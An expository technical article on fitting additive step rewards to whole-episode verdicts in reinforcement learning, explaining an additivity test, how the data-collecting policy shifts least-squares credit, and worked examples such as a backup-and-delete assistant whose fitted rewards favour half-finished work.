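# Distortions from fitting additive step rewards to holistic episode verdicts

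## What does it mean to fit step rewards to a verdict on a whole episode?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. In the textbook version, the agent receives a reward after every action. For many real tasks, though, a person, or a program standing in for one, gives only a single score to the finished job. A common approach, called return decomposition, is to use regression to find step rewards that add up to the score for each run, and then train the agent on those rewards. This works well if the person's judgment really is a sum over steps. Often it isn't, but the regression still produces ordinary-looking rewards for every step.

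Suppose an office assistant program has to free up disk space by backing up a folder and then deleting the original. One complete run of the program is an episode (many papers say trajectory). Its policy is the rule it uses to choose commands, possibly at random. After the run, the owner of the files checks the disk and gives the whole episode a single score, the verdict V, which is 1 if the original folder is gone and a good backup exists, and 0 otherwise. A step reward is a number attached to one step, such as the delete command. It can depend only on the step description, which is the information about that step that the reward function receives. This is usually the current state of the system and the action the agent takes in it.

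### Why people judge episodes and algorithms need steps

One reason to ask for a verdict on the whole episode is that scoring every step takes a lot of work. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, where somebody would have to score every action the car takes in every situation. A person might refuse to do this or take far too long. The paper's other example is a software interface with several screens. Users who are asked to rate each screen lose patience, which can bias their ratings downward.

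Even a patient, well-paid judge may not know what reward to give each step. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, point out that nobody knows how to write a useful reward for each movement of a robot folding laundry, though anyone can see at the end whether the clothes are folded. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, let the judge pick from several grades for the whole episode, which carry more information than a pass or fail and are still easy to give. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, observe that existing records often hold only the outcome, such as whether a patient recovered or a reviewer accepted a proof.

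One number at the end of a long episode carries little information about which parts of the behaviour helped and which hurt. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for studying feedback on shorter segments. Some algorithms can still use the raw total. REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, multiplies it by a term for every action in the episode, so that all the actions in a successful run become more likely. Suppose the assistant backs up the folder, renames forty unrelated files, deletes the original, and receives a verdict of 1. The pointless renaming is reinforced as much as the backup, and the algorithm can separate the two only by averaging over many runs. Efroni and colleagues note that where good behaviour is hard to find by chance, the number of episodes this takes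 can grow exponentially with their length. Dynamic programming, the standard method for planning when the workings of the environment are known, adds up rewards backwards from the last step, so it needs a number for each step before it can start.

### The least-squares estimator

The estimator that Efroni and colleagues analyse is ordinary linear regression. Let there be $S$ states and $A$ actions, so $SA$ possible state-action pairs, and let each episode last $H$ steps. Turn episode $l$ into a list $\hat d_l$ of $SA$ counts, one for each pair, recording how often the agent was in that state and took that action. Write $\hat V_l$ for the score of the episode. Then look for the list $r$ of step rewards whose sums come closest to the scores:

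$$\hat r_k = \arg\min_r \sum_{l=1}^{k} \left(\hat d_l^{\top} r - \hat V_l\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert r\rVert^2 .$$

The product $\hat d_l^{\top} r$ is the reward of each pair times the number of visits to it, added up over the episode. The small penalty $\lambda\lVert r\rVert^2$ guarantees a unique answer when the data leave some rewards undetermined. As with any regression of this kind, the answer has a closed form:

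$$\hat r_k = \left(D_k^{\top} D_k + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \sum_{l=1}^{k} \hat d_l \hat V_l ,$$

where the rows of the matrix $D_k$ are the count lists of the first $k$ episodes.

A toy example shows how the fit can recover separate rewards from totals alone. A delivery robot uses two corridors, and its score is the number of metres it covers. In one episode it takes corridor A twice and corridor B once, for a total of 80. In another it takes A once and B twice, for a total of 70. The count lists are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so $D^{\top}D$ has 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it, and the sum of counts times scores is (230, 220). With the penalty set to zero, the formula gives the correct lengths, 30 metres for A and 20 for B.

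The same idea also works without a table of counts. Ren and Xie minimise the same squared error over a general class of reward functions, and larger systems commonly use a neural network instead of the table. In each case, the resulting step rewards are the additive fit.

What makes the corridor example work is the assumption that the score is a sum. In the model of Efroni and colleagues every visit to a state-action pair yields a random reward between 0 and 1, whose average depends on that pair alone, and the learner sees the total. Under this assumption they prove that the estimate concentrates around the true reward. With high probability, and for every $k$ at once,

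$$\lVert r - \hat r_k \rVert_{A_k} \le \sqrt{\tfrac14 SAH \log\frac{1+kH^2/\lambda}{\delta/10}} + \sqrt{\lambda SA}, \qquad A_k = D_k^{\top}D_k+\lambda I ,$$

where $\delta/10$ is the permitted probability of failure. The odd-looking norm on the left has a plain meaning. Its square is the sum, over all $k$ past episodes, of the squared error in the predicted total, plus a small term from the penalty. The right-hand side grows only as the square root of a logarithm of $k$. So the average squared error per past episode shrinks roughly like $1/k$. The bound promises nothing much about a step that no past episode contained.

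This leads to a guarantee on regret, the expected verdict of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner chose. Efroni and colleagues show that total regret over $K$ episodes grows only as $\sqrt K$ if the learner also tries steps it is unsure about. The bound on average regret per episode therefore falls as $1/\sqrt K$, so four times as many episodes halve it. When the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, the bound on total regret is $SAH\sqrt K$ up to logarithmic factors, but the algorithm that achieves it is computationally hard to run. Their practical algorithm, which also learns how the environment responds, has the looser bound $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$ (for $SA \ge H$).

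These are good guarantees, and later work has confirmed that missing step scores make learning only slightly harder as long as the sum assumption holds. For learning from a fixed dataset, Ren and Xie show that coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, one factor of $H$ more than with a reward at every step. Liu and colleagues cut each episode into $m$ equal segments and reveal a noisy sum of the rewards in each. They were surprised to find that, when the dynamics are known, the number of segments does not change the achievable regret beyond logarithmic factors.

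Learning from one score per episode adds little difficulty when the score is the sum of the step rewards, but other kinds of score can make it much harder. Liu and colleagues study a learner that sees a yes or no for each segment, with a probability that is a logistic function of the segment's total reward. They find that regret carries a factor exponential in $H/m$, and that no algorithm can avoid it. Ren and Xie consider a verdict that is 1 only when every step succeeds. Any method that learns from a fixed dataset may then need on the order of $2^H$ episodes to do anything useful, even when actions have fully predictable effects.

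Efroni and colleagues state the assumption that an episode's score is a sum of step rewards, and suggest extending the method to scores that are a nonlinear function of such a sum. Chatterji and colleagues replace the additive score with a logistic model of success. In practice, though, the closed form above can be applied to any list of scores, and its output doesn't show whether those scores are actually sums of step rewards.

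### A test for additivity

Call a verdict additive, relative to a given step description, if some choice of step rewards adds up to exactly that verdict on every possible episode. For an episode of two steps there is a simple way to check. Let $a$ and $a'$ be two options for the first step, $b$ and $b'$ two options for the second, and suppose that any first option can go with any second one. If the verdict is additive, then

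$$V(a,b) + V(a',b') = V(a,b') + V(a',b).$$

Exchanging the second steps between two episodes cannot change their combined total, because both pairings contain the same four step rewards, one for each option.

Conversely, if the equation is true for every choice of options, the verdict can be written as a sum of step rewards. Let $a_0$ and $b_0$ be fixed reference options for the two steps. The first step gets the reward $V(a,b_0)$ and the second gets $V(a_0,b) - V(a_0,b_0)$. By the equation, these add up to $V(a,b)$. For longer episodes in which every combination of steps is possible, the same test applies to each pair of steps with all the others held fixed.

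Distance covered passes the test. If the first leg of a trip is 30 or 50 metres and the second is 20 or 40, the left side is 50 + 90 and the right side is 70 + 70, so both equal 140.

The owner's verdict on the office assistant fails this test. The assistant first backs up the folder or skips the backup, then deletes the folder or leaves it alone. Doing both steps gets 1 and doing neither gets 0, so the left side is 1. Backing up without deleting and deleting without backing up each get 0, so the right side is 0. No assignment of rewards to the four options can reproduce this verdict, however much data the regression has. An owner who gave half a point for each completed step would pass the test, but would also give half a point to an assistant that destroyed files by deleting the folder without a backup.

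Decision theorists have for decades stated this condition in terms of gambles. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, call the components of an outcome additively independent if a person's preferences between gambles depend only on each component's probability, not on which components tend to occur together. A utility function can be written as a sum with one term per component exactly when this holds. In their example, a person assigns 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. One gamble gives all four outcomes equal chances, and the other is a coin flip between having both goods and having neither. Both gambles give an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth, but the first is worth 2 and the second 2.5, so additive independence fails. The exchange test shows the same failure directly, since 5 +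 0 is not 2 + 1.

A policy is in effect a gamble over episodes, so the same point applies to policies. Suppose one assistant flips a coin and then does both steps or neither, while another flips a coin to decide which one of the two steps to do. The first gets an average verdict of 1/2 and the second gets 0. But both back up half the time and delete half the time, so any reward that is a sum over those choices must have the same average for both.

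Whether a verdict is additive depends on both the verdict and the step description. Suppose the state shows whether a good backup exists. Then "delete with a backup in place" and "delete with no backup" are different steps, and the verdict becomes additive because the reward function can give 1 for the former and 0 for every other step. The exchange that earlier showed the verdict was not additive is no longer possible, because an assistant that skipped the backup cannot go on to delete with one in place. If the step description contains the full history of the episode, every verdict becomes additive, though this has drawbacks.

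### Why ordinary verdicts fail it

The clearest cause of distortion is a goal with requirements that must all be met. A reviewer is right to reject a proof with nine sound steps and one false one, but a sum of equal step rewards would give it nine-tenths of the credit. Ren and Xie warn that forcing such a goal into a sum of rewards can change what the agent optimises.

Additive step rewards can also miss the order of events. An assistant that deletes the folder and then runs the backup has issued the same two commands as one that did the job properly. If each step is described only by its command, the two episodes contain the same number of each kind of step, so every additive reward gives them the same total, though the owner certainly would not. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) gives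 a cleaner example, a small navigation task in which treasure is worth something only if the agent has first picked up a key elsewhere. The state contains only the agent's position, which isn't enough to tell whether standing on the treasure is worth 1 or 0. The problem also arises in tasks that weren't designed to cause it. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when a player in the video game Minecraft is told to "shear the sheep to obtain wool", a single state or change of state can be too little to tell whether the player has done so.

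The last cause is the person judging the episode. Early and colleagues observe that previous work on learning rewards from people typically assumes that a person scores each moment independently and adds up the scores, and they doubt that human memory works this way. Direct evidence on this question comes mostly from studies of pain.

In the best-known experiment (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*), 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about a degree but remained unpleasant. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus some extra. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. If people added up their discomfort, none would have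 chosen it. A similar proportion, 24 of 37, chose the longer trial when the experimenters repeated the study without asking for moment-by-moment ratings.

Kahneman and colleagues favour the peak-end rule as the explanation. Under this rule, a person looking back on an episode judges it largely by its most intense moment and its final moment, and gives little weight to how long it lasted. Their evidence on observers matters more here than the cold-water results, because an overseer judges somebody else's episode. They describe an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman in which people read a stranger's discomfort ratings, one for every five minutes, and judged the episode as a whole. People judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less bad than 2-5-8. The sums are 19 and 15, which rank the two series the wrong way round, while the averages of peak and end are 6 and 8. The peak-end average accounted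 for 94% of the variation in judgments, and duration added only 3 percentage points. Doctors and nurses who attended colonoscopies lasting from 4 to 69 minutes also rated their patients' overall discomfort by its worst and last moments, and the length of the procedure had no bearing on their ratings.

The effect has held up, with limits. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-and-end intensity and later ratings, and essentially no effect of duration. But the overall average of the experience predicted ratings about as well. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of people working on a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how they later rated the effort, but the running total did not. The rule looks weaker for milder experiences. *End-of-visit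 experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of three national samples in which the average feeling over a day, weighted by duration, best predicted how people rated the day, and endings hardly counted. Kahneman and colleagues did not claim that only peaks and endings matter, or that people always ignore duration.

If all episodes have the same length, an average passes the exchange test because it is just a sum divided by a constant. An additive fit can also handle a heavy weight on the ending, provided the step description shows which step is last. Neglect of duration becomes a problem when episodes differ in length, as they do for most agents that decide for themselves when to stop. Weighting the peak is a problem at any length. For example, suppose each of two steps has a discomfort of 2 or 8, and the episode's rating is the average of its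 peak and final discomfort. An episode with two mild steps gets 2 and one with two harsh steps gets 8, for a total of 10. The mixed episodes get 8 when the harsh step comes last and 5 when it comes first, for a total of 13, so the rating fails the exchange test.

All of these people were rating pain, effort or mood. Someone checking whether an assistant deleted the right folder may well be more systematic, especially with a checklist. But if every box must be ticked for the episode to pass, the verdict is still not a sum of the scores for each item.

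## Why does the fitted credit depend on the policy that collected the data?

When no sum of step rewards equals the verdict, least squares returns the sum that comes closest to it on average over the episodes in the data. The policy that collected the data determines which episodes are common, and therefore which errors count most in the fit. Data from two different policies can therefore lead to different step rewards for the same task and overseer.

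For example, an assistant that has to pay an invoice can use a card, a bank transfer, both or neither. The owner's verdict is 1 if the supplier receives the money exactly once and 0 otherwise. If the step description holds only the command, the verdict fails the exchange test, because paying twice and not paying at all have a combined score of 0, while the two single payments have a combined score of 2.

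Now suppose the data policy pays by card half the time and, independently, makes the transfer in 10% of episodes. The fit gives the card payment a credit of +0.8, meaning the fitted reward is 0.8 higher when the assistant pays by card than when it doesn't. If the data policy makes the transfer in 90% of episodes instead, the credit is −0.8. The sign changes because a card payment usually settles the bill in the first dataset but usually pays it a second time in the other.

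### The closest sum

Let $w(\tau)$ be the probability that the data policy produces episode $\tau$, and let $x_t$ be the step description at step $t$. With plenty of data and a negligible penalty, the additive fit minimises

$$\sum_\tau w(\tau)\Big(V(\tau)-\sum_t r(x_t)\Big)^2 .$$

A complete list of verdicts, one for each possible episode, is a point in a space with one axis per episode. The lists that some choice of step rewards can produce form a flat surface in that space. Least squares projects the actual verdicts onto this surface by finding the nearest point. The data policy determines the weights $w(\tau)$, which set the scale of each axis, so changing the policy changes the distances and usually changes which point is nearest. But if the verdicts are additive, their point already lies on the surface, so it is the nearest point under any weights.

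Statisticians have studied this for decades as regression under misspecification, where the fitted equation has the wrong form. Buja, Berk and colleagues prove in *Models as Approximations I* (2014) that the coefficients of a linear regression depend on where the data fall if and only if the true average response is nonlinear. They point out that two studies with the same variables and model can therefore reach different coefficients even if neither made a mistake. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) attributes this dependence to the combination of a model of the wrong form and inputs that vary at random.

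If the verdict is additive, the policy that collected the data affects only the precision of the fitted credit. Suppose the steps are independent and the overseer's scores have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $N$ episodes, the fitted credit for a step has a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$, where $p$ is how often the agent takes that step. The standard error for a step the agent takes 1% of the time is about five times that for a step it takes half the time. With more data, both credits converge to their true values.

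More data doesn't close the gap between the two estimates in the invoice example. As the datasets grow, one estimate converges to +0.8 and the other to −0.8. Buja and colleagues also show that the coefficients of a misspecified regression vary from sample to sample even when the response contains no noise. Two batches of episodes from the same policy will therefore give slightly different credits, however consistent the overseer is.

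### Credit when the steps are independent

When the data policy decides independently whether to do each step, the credits have a simple formula. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the agent does step $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_i$ be the probability of doing it. The additive fit is $c+\sum_i r_i x_i$, where the constant $c$ collects the rewards for not doing each step and $r_i$ is the credit of step $i$.

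At the least-squares solution, the prediction error has no correlation with any step. If it did, adjusting that step's credit slightly would reduce the error. It follows that

$$\operatorname{Cov}(V,x_i)=\sum_j r_j\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,x_i)=r_i\,p_i(1-p_i),$$

because independence makes every other covariance in the sum zero. For a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1, it is also true that

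$$\operatorname{Cov}(V,x_i)=p_i(1-p_i)\big(E[V\mid x_i=1]-E[V\mid x_i=0]\big).$$

Dividing both by $p_i(1-p_i)$ gives

$$r_i=E[V\mid x_i=1]-E[V\mid x_i=0].$$

Since the other steps are independent of step $i$, they occur equally often in both averages. So a step's credit is the average change in the verdict from doing it, when the agent does the other steps as often as the data policy does. The step's own frequency $p_i$ cancels out. In the invoice example, if $q$ is the chance of a transfer, the average verdict is $1-q$ with the card payment and $q$ without it. The credit is therefore $1-2q$, which is positive when transfers happen less than half the time, negative when they happen more than half the time, and zero when $q$ is one half.

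The data policy can greatly change the size of a step's credit without changing its sign. Suppose the assistant can save copies of a file in three places, and the verdict is 1 if at least two copies exist. The first copy changes the verdict only when exactly one of the other two exists, so its credit is $p_2(1-p_3)+p_3(1-p_2)$, where $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the probabilities that the data policy saves the second and third copies. If the policy saves each copy half the time, the credit is 0.5. If it saves each copy 90% of the time, the credit drops to 0.18, because the other two copies are usually enough.

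Game theorists reached the same formula while measuring the power of voters. A cooperative game assigns a value to every possible coalition of players. Here, the players are steps, a coalition is the set of steps the agent did, and its value is the verdict. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) derives the sum of individual contributions that best approximates the game when each player $i$ joins independently with probability $p_i$. A player's coefficient in this sum, the weighted Banzhaf index, is the expected difference the player makes to the value. The paper also shows that the index equals the derivative of the expected value with respect to $p_i$, which ties it to the policy gradient.

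The better-known indexes correspond to particular choices of weights. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) reports that Hammer and Holzman obtained the ordinary Banzhaf value by weighting all coalitions equally. This is equivalent to a data policy that decides each step by a fair coin flip. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint payoff fairly, comes from different weights and a requirement that the shares add up to the value of the full coalition. In the three-copies example, each copy has a Banzhaf value of 1/2 and a Shapley value of 1/3. So appealing to fairness still requires choosing a weighting.

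A similar formula appears in multi-agent learning, where several agents act at the same moment and share one reward. A popular method, the value-decomposition network, fits the value of the team's joint action as a sum of one term per agent. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, solve this regression for $n$ agents that chose their actions independently when the data were collected. In the simplest case, where every agent sees the full state, agent $i$'s term for action $a_i$ is

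$$E\big[y(a_i,a_{-i})\big]-\frac{n-1}{n}E[y],$$

where $y$ is the value to be fitted and $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, averaged over the data. Constants that cancel across agents can be added freely. The subtracted part is the same for all of an agent's actions, so the difference between two actions is exactly the credit formula, now with any number of options. Subtracting it makes the shares add up. If every joint action is worth 1, each agent gets $1/n$.

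Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of data can make Q-learning diverge, as well as shift the credits. In Q-learning, each round of fitted values helps set the targets for the next, so errors can compound. In their task with two agents and two states, uniformly random data make the values grow without limit from any starting point if the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, is above 0.8. If the agents instead mostly follow the current policy and explore only a little, at least one stable solution exists that gives the optimal policy.

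Similar problems appeared in larger systems. On nine maps of the video game StarCraft II, a value-decomposition network performed poorly when it learned from a fixed dataset, even though another network of the same kind had generated that dataset during its own training. Two methods that can represent more than sums did much better on the same data. These experiments fit long-run values rather than step rewards, so they parallel return decomposition but don't test it directly.

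### When steps go together

Most agents don't choose their steps independently. A sensible assistant deletes a folder because it has just backed it up. The least-squares equations still hold, but the covariances between steps no longer vanish, and each credit depends on all the others. One way to compute the credit of step $i$ is to predict $x_i$ from the other steps by linear regression and keep the part left over, $\tilde x_i$. Then

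$$r_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(V,\tilde x_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde x_i)} .$$

If the verdict isn't additive, a step's fitted credit depends on the whole pattern of which steps occur together, and the step's own frequency no longer has to cancel out. A formula as simple as the one for independent steps probably doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues prove that a general closed form for their regression would also give one for a broad class of least-squares problems with no known analytical solution.

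When the verdict really is a sum of step rewards, this adjustment avoids crediting a step just because it tends to occur with another step that matters. Suppose the verdict depends on step 1 alone, the agent does step 1 half the time, and its choice at step 2 matches its choice at step 1 in 90% of episodes. Step 2 is then correlated with success but gets no credit. The best linear prediction of step 2 from step 1 is 0.9 when the agent does step 1 and 0.1 when it doesn't. Subtracting that prediction leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with step 1, and therefore with the verdict.

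This protection can fail when the verdict isn't a sum. In the invoice example, suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the assistant makes the card payment, and another decides whether it makes the transfer. The assistant then checks its records and files a receipt with probability 90% if there was exactly one payment and 10% otherwise. The receipt doesn't affect the owner's verdict. Neither payment alone correlates with the verdict or the receipt, so the fit gives both payments zero credit and gives the receipt 0.8. An assistant trained on these rewards would learn to file receipts and would get no reward for paying the bill.

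Adding more episodes from the same policy would not change this result. Whether the assistant files the receipt carries information about how the two payments combine, which no sum over the payments can express, so including filing in the regression improves the prediction. If the assistant always filed the receipt after exactly one payment and never otherwise, the fit would be perfect.

A different problem arises when the data never separate two steps. If step 2 always copies step 1 and the verdict depends on step 1 alone, any two credits that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. The ridge penalty in the estimator of Efroni and colleagues then determines the split. An even split has the smallest sum of squares, so each step's credit approaches $\tfrac12$ as the penalty shrinks towards zero. A later policy that does step 2 without step 1 would receive half the reward for a worthless episode.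 With a neural network, the split also depends on the network's design and how it was trained.

The penalty also affects the credit when the data separate the steps only occasionally. One of Efroni and colleagues' algorithms sets $\lambda$ to the number of steps, which is 2 here. Suppose that, in twenty episodes, nine include both steps, nine include neither, and each step appears alone once. The useless step 2 then gets a credit of 0.2. That credit falls to 0.04 with 200 episodes in the same proportions, and to 0.004 with 2,000.

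With a penalty, the data policy can influence the credits even when the verdict is additive. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) gives the condition under which ridge regression avoids this. The response must be linear, and the penalty matrix must be proportional to the data's matrix of average products between variables. A penalty that treats all rewards alike generally isn't proportional to that matrix. The penalty's influence fades as data accumulate, but only for steps that the data policy doesn't always take together.

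### Averaging instead of regressing

A simpler way to get step rewards is to skip the regression. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, give each state-action pair the average score of all the episodes that contain it:

$$r(s,a)=E\big[V(\tau)\mid (s,a)\in\tau\big].$$

This is uniform redistribution. Apart from a constant factor, it spreads each verdict evenly over the steps of its episode and then averages what each step has received. It needs no reward model. In the experiments, the agent keeps updating the averages from its own past episodes, so the data policy is a mixture of its current and earlier policies.

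When the steps are independent, the least-squares credit for a step equals the average verdict of episodes with that step minus the average verdict of episodes without it. When the steps are correlated, this difference also includes the effects of other steps that tend to occur with it. In the copying example, the average verdict is 0.9 for episodes with step 2 and 0.1 for episodes without it, so a useless step looks almost as valuable as the one that matters, although least squares assigns it zero credit. The error in the averages comes from the policy's copying, since the verdict in this example is exactly a sum of step rewards.

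Gangwani and colleagues show the effect of the data in their appendix, using a small task with two choices and four possible episodes, one worth 3 and the rest worth 1. If all four are equally common, the two actions in the best episode each score 2 and the alternatives score 1. If the best episode makes up about 70% of the data, those two actions score 2.75 and the alternatives still score 1, so the gap grows from 1 to 1.75. With plain least squares, the gap grows less, from 1 to about 1.27.

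Gangwani and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky data-collection policy could produce deceptive rewards and lead to unintended behaviour, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments. But their main tests were simulated walking and running tasks, where the episode's score was the total of the simulator's usual step rewards. Those tests provide little evidence about verdicts that aren't sums.

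Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, developed a method that lies between least squares and averaging. Their aim was to save computation, since ordinary return decomposition has to process every step of a long episode to make a single prediction. Randomized return decomposition draws $K$ of the $H$ steps at random, adds up their rewards, multiplies by $H/K$, and compares the result with the verdict. The scaled sum equals the full sum on average, but it varies with the steps drawn, and that variation adds to the expected squared error. The loss therefore splits into two parts:

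$$L_K(r)=L_{\text{LS}}(r)+E_\tau\!\left[H^2\operatorname{Var}_{t\in\tau}\big(r(x_t)\big)\cdot\frac1K\left(1-\frac{K-1}{H-1}\right)\right].$$

$L_{\text{LS}}$ is the ordinary least-squares loss. The extra term penalises rewards that differ within an episode, and $K$ sets its weight. With $K=H$ the last factor is 0 and the method is plain least squares. With $K=1$ the factor is 1. If all episodes also have the same length, the method is then uniform redistribution on a smaller scale, because the best reward for a step is the average verdict of the episodes containing it, divided by $H$.

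The copying example shows the effect of the penalty. With two steps, $K$ can only be 1 or 2, so the middle row below sets the last factor to 0.1 directly.

| Estimator | Credit of step 1 | Credit of step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares ($K=2$) | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty factor of 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Uniform redistribution ($K=1$) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Despite this bias, the method did better with the penalty than without it in most of the simulated movement tasks that Ren and colleagues tested. Episodes had up to 1,000 steps, and the tests used $K=64$, which makes the factor about 0.015. Ren and colleagues argue that plain return decomposition is badly underdetermined, because there are far fewer episode scores than steps, and that the penalty steers the fit towards smooth rewards. Larger values of $K$ generally did better, with little gain beyond 64. The scores were again sums of step rewards, so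 the results show that smoothing can help when data are scarce, but not that it helps when the verdict isn't such a sum.

### Comparing fits from two policies

Because the fitted credit depends on the policy, comparing fits from two policies can reveal the problem. The policies should do the steps at different rates, and the same overseer should judge both sets of episodes. If the verdict is additive, step rewards fitted separately to each set should agree up to sampling error. The card payment's credits of +0.8 and −0.8 don't agree. The receipt's credit also changes, dropping from 0.8 to 0 if the second policy files receipts at random.

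Checking how well a single fit predicts the verdicts is less informative. A poor fit may only mean that the overseer's scores are noisy, and a good fit may come from a habit such as the receipt filing. Narrow data can also make the model look better than it is. Buja and colleagues show that a straight line can fit a curve well over a short range and badly over a longer one. Similarly, if the policy that collected the data nearly always does the same thing, there are few chances to see how its steps combine.

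A single varied dataset can stand in for data from two policies. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) explains that a weighted regression is in effect an ordinary regression on a population with a different mix of cases. Buja and colleagues turn this into a test by fitting the same data under two sets of weights and checking whether the coefficients differ. They credit the idea to White (1980), in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*. The weights may depend on the steps but not on the verdict, since favouring successful episodes would change the average verdict for a given set of steps. The choice of weights affects how much the test can detect. According to the lecture notes *Additional Topics on Linear Regression*, White later suggested putting more weight where the linear approximation is bad, using the squared errors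 of the first fit to estimate where that is.

The comparison needs error bars that don't assume the model is right. Buja and colleagues use the bootstrap, which redraws complete cases from the data at random and repeats the fit many times. Here a case is a whole episode with its verdict. The usual textbook formula can give badly misleading standard errors. In their regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the bootstrap standard error for the share of industrial land was 1.8 times the textbook one, which made an apparently clear effect unconvincing.

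Two fits can give the same credits even when the verdict isn't additive. In the three-copies example, every copy gets a credit of 0.18 whether the data comes from a policy that saves each copy 10% of the time or one that saves each copy 90% of the time. But the predicted total for an episode with no saved copies is about −0.03 in the first fit and about 0.49 in the second. Comparing fits is therefore more informative when it covers predictions for whole episodes as well as credits.

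The two fits may also disagree because the overseer became stricter between batches, because one policy takes actions that the step description leaves out, or because a strong penalty affects the fits differently.

Buja and colleagues regard some misspecification as nearly universal, and find it more useful to ask where a model is misspecified than whether it is. In the Los Angeles data, they gradually shifted the weight on observations from low to high values of each variable and tracked that variable's coefficient. The coefficient for the share of minority residents went from negative to positive, while the one for industrial land stayed fairly steady. The same exercise on step rewards would show which credits depend on the policy that collected the data.

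## What goes wrong when every step is required?

Many jobs have value only when every part is finished. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests AI agents on office work that spans several applications, such as creating one sales lead, updating another and sending an email. A program then inspects the applications, and the agent scores only if every check passes. Shepard and Salimans give no partial credit because "Businesses do not want partially completed workflows."

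A conjunctive verdict is 1 if the agent completes every required step and 0 otherwise. The chain of required steps can be long even in a simple task. *TrajEvolve* (2026) examines a successful run in a simulated household, where the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. The researchers removed steps from the run one at a time and replayed the rest. The first four steps, fruitless searches through drawers, were unnecessary. Removing any of the other six, in which the agent located, grasped, cleaned and delivered the knife, made the task fail.

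As the exchange test showed, no sum of step rewards can reproduce a verdict that requires every step. The closest sum rewards unfinished work, by an amount that depends on how often the data policy completes each step.

### Two required steps

Consider the assistant that backs up a folder and then deletes the original, and suppose each step description contains only the command. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the assistant makes the backup and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be 1 if it deletes the original and 0 otherwise. The verdict is $V=x_1x_2$. The data policy makes the backup with probability $p_1$ and, independently, deletes the original with probability $p_2$.

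When steps are independent, a step's credit is the average change in the verdict from doing it. A backup changes the verdict only if the assistant also deletes, so its credit is $p_2$. Deleting changes the verdict only if there is a backup, so its credit is $p_1$. The constant has to bring the average prediction into line with the average verdict, which is $p_1p_2$. Each of the two credits already contributes $p_1p_2$ on average, so the constant is $-p_1p_2$:

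$$\hat V = p_2x_1+p_1x_2-p_1p_2 .$$

The error has a tidy form:

$$V-\hat V=(x_1-p_1)(x_2-p_2).$$

This product averages zero and is not correlated with either step, which confirms that the fit is the least-squares one. Its sign shows the direction of every error. The product is negative when the assistant does exactly one step, so the fit gives half-finished work too much reward, whatever the two probabilities are. The fit gives too little reward when the assistant does both steps or neither.

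The table compares a data policy that does each step half the time with a cautious policy that nearly always backs up but rarely deletes.

| Episode | Verdict | Fitted total at (0.5, 0.5) | Fitted total at (0.9, 0.1) | Share of data at (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 0 | −0.25 | −0.09 | 9% |
| Backup only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 81% |
| Delete only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1% |
| Both steps | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 9% |

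When step rewards are fitted to the cautious policy's data, an episode that deletes the only copy of the folder earns 0.81, nearly as much as one that does the job properly. An episode that makes a backup and stops there, which harms nobody, earns 0.01. The owner gives both episodes 0.

The 0.81 appears twice in the table because the fitted total for deleting without a backup, $p_1(1-p_2)$, equals the share of episodes in which the assistant makes a backup but doesn't delete the folder. The more common these harmless, half-finished episodes are in the data, the higher the fitted total for deleting without a backup.

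The usual measure of fit does little to reveal the problem. For the cautious policy, the average squared error is $p_1(1-p_1)p_2(1-p_2)=0.0081$, against a verdict variance of 0.0819, so the fit explains 90% of the variance. With the fifty-fifty policy, the fit explains only 67%, even though its largest overestimate of the verdict is smaller, at 0.25. The cautious policy's fit looks better because its worst error falls on a kind of episode that makes up only 1% of the data.

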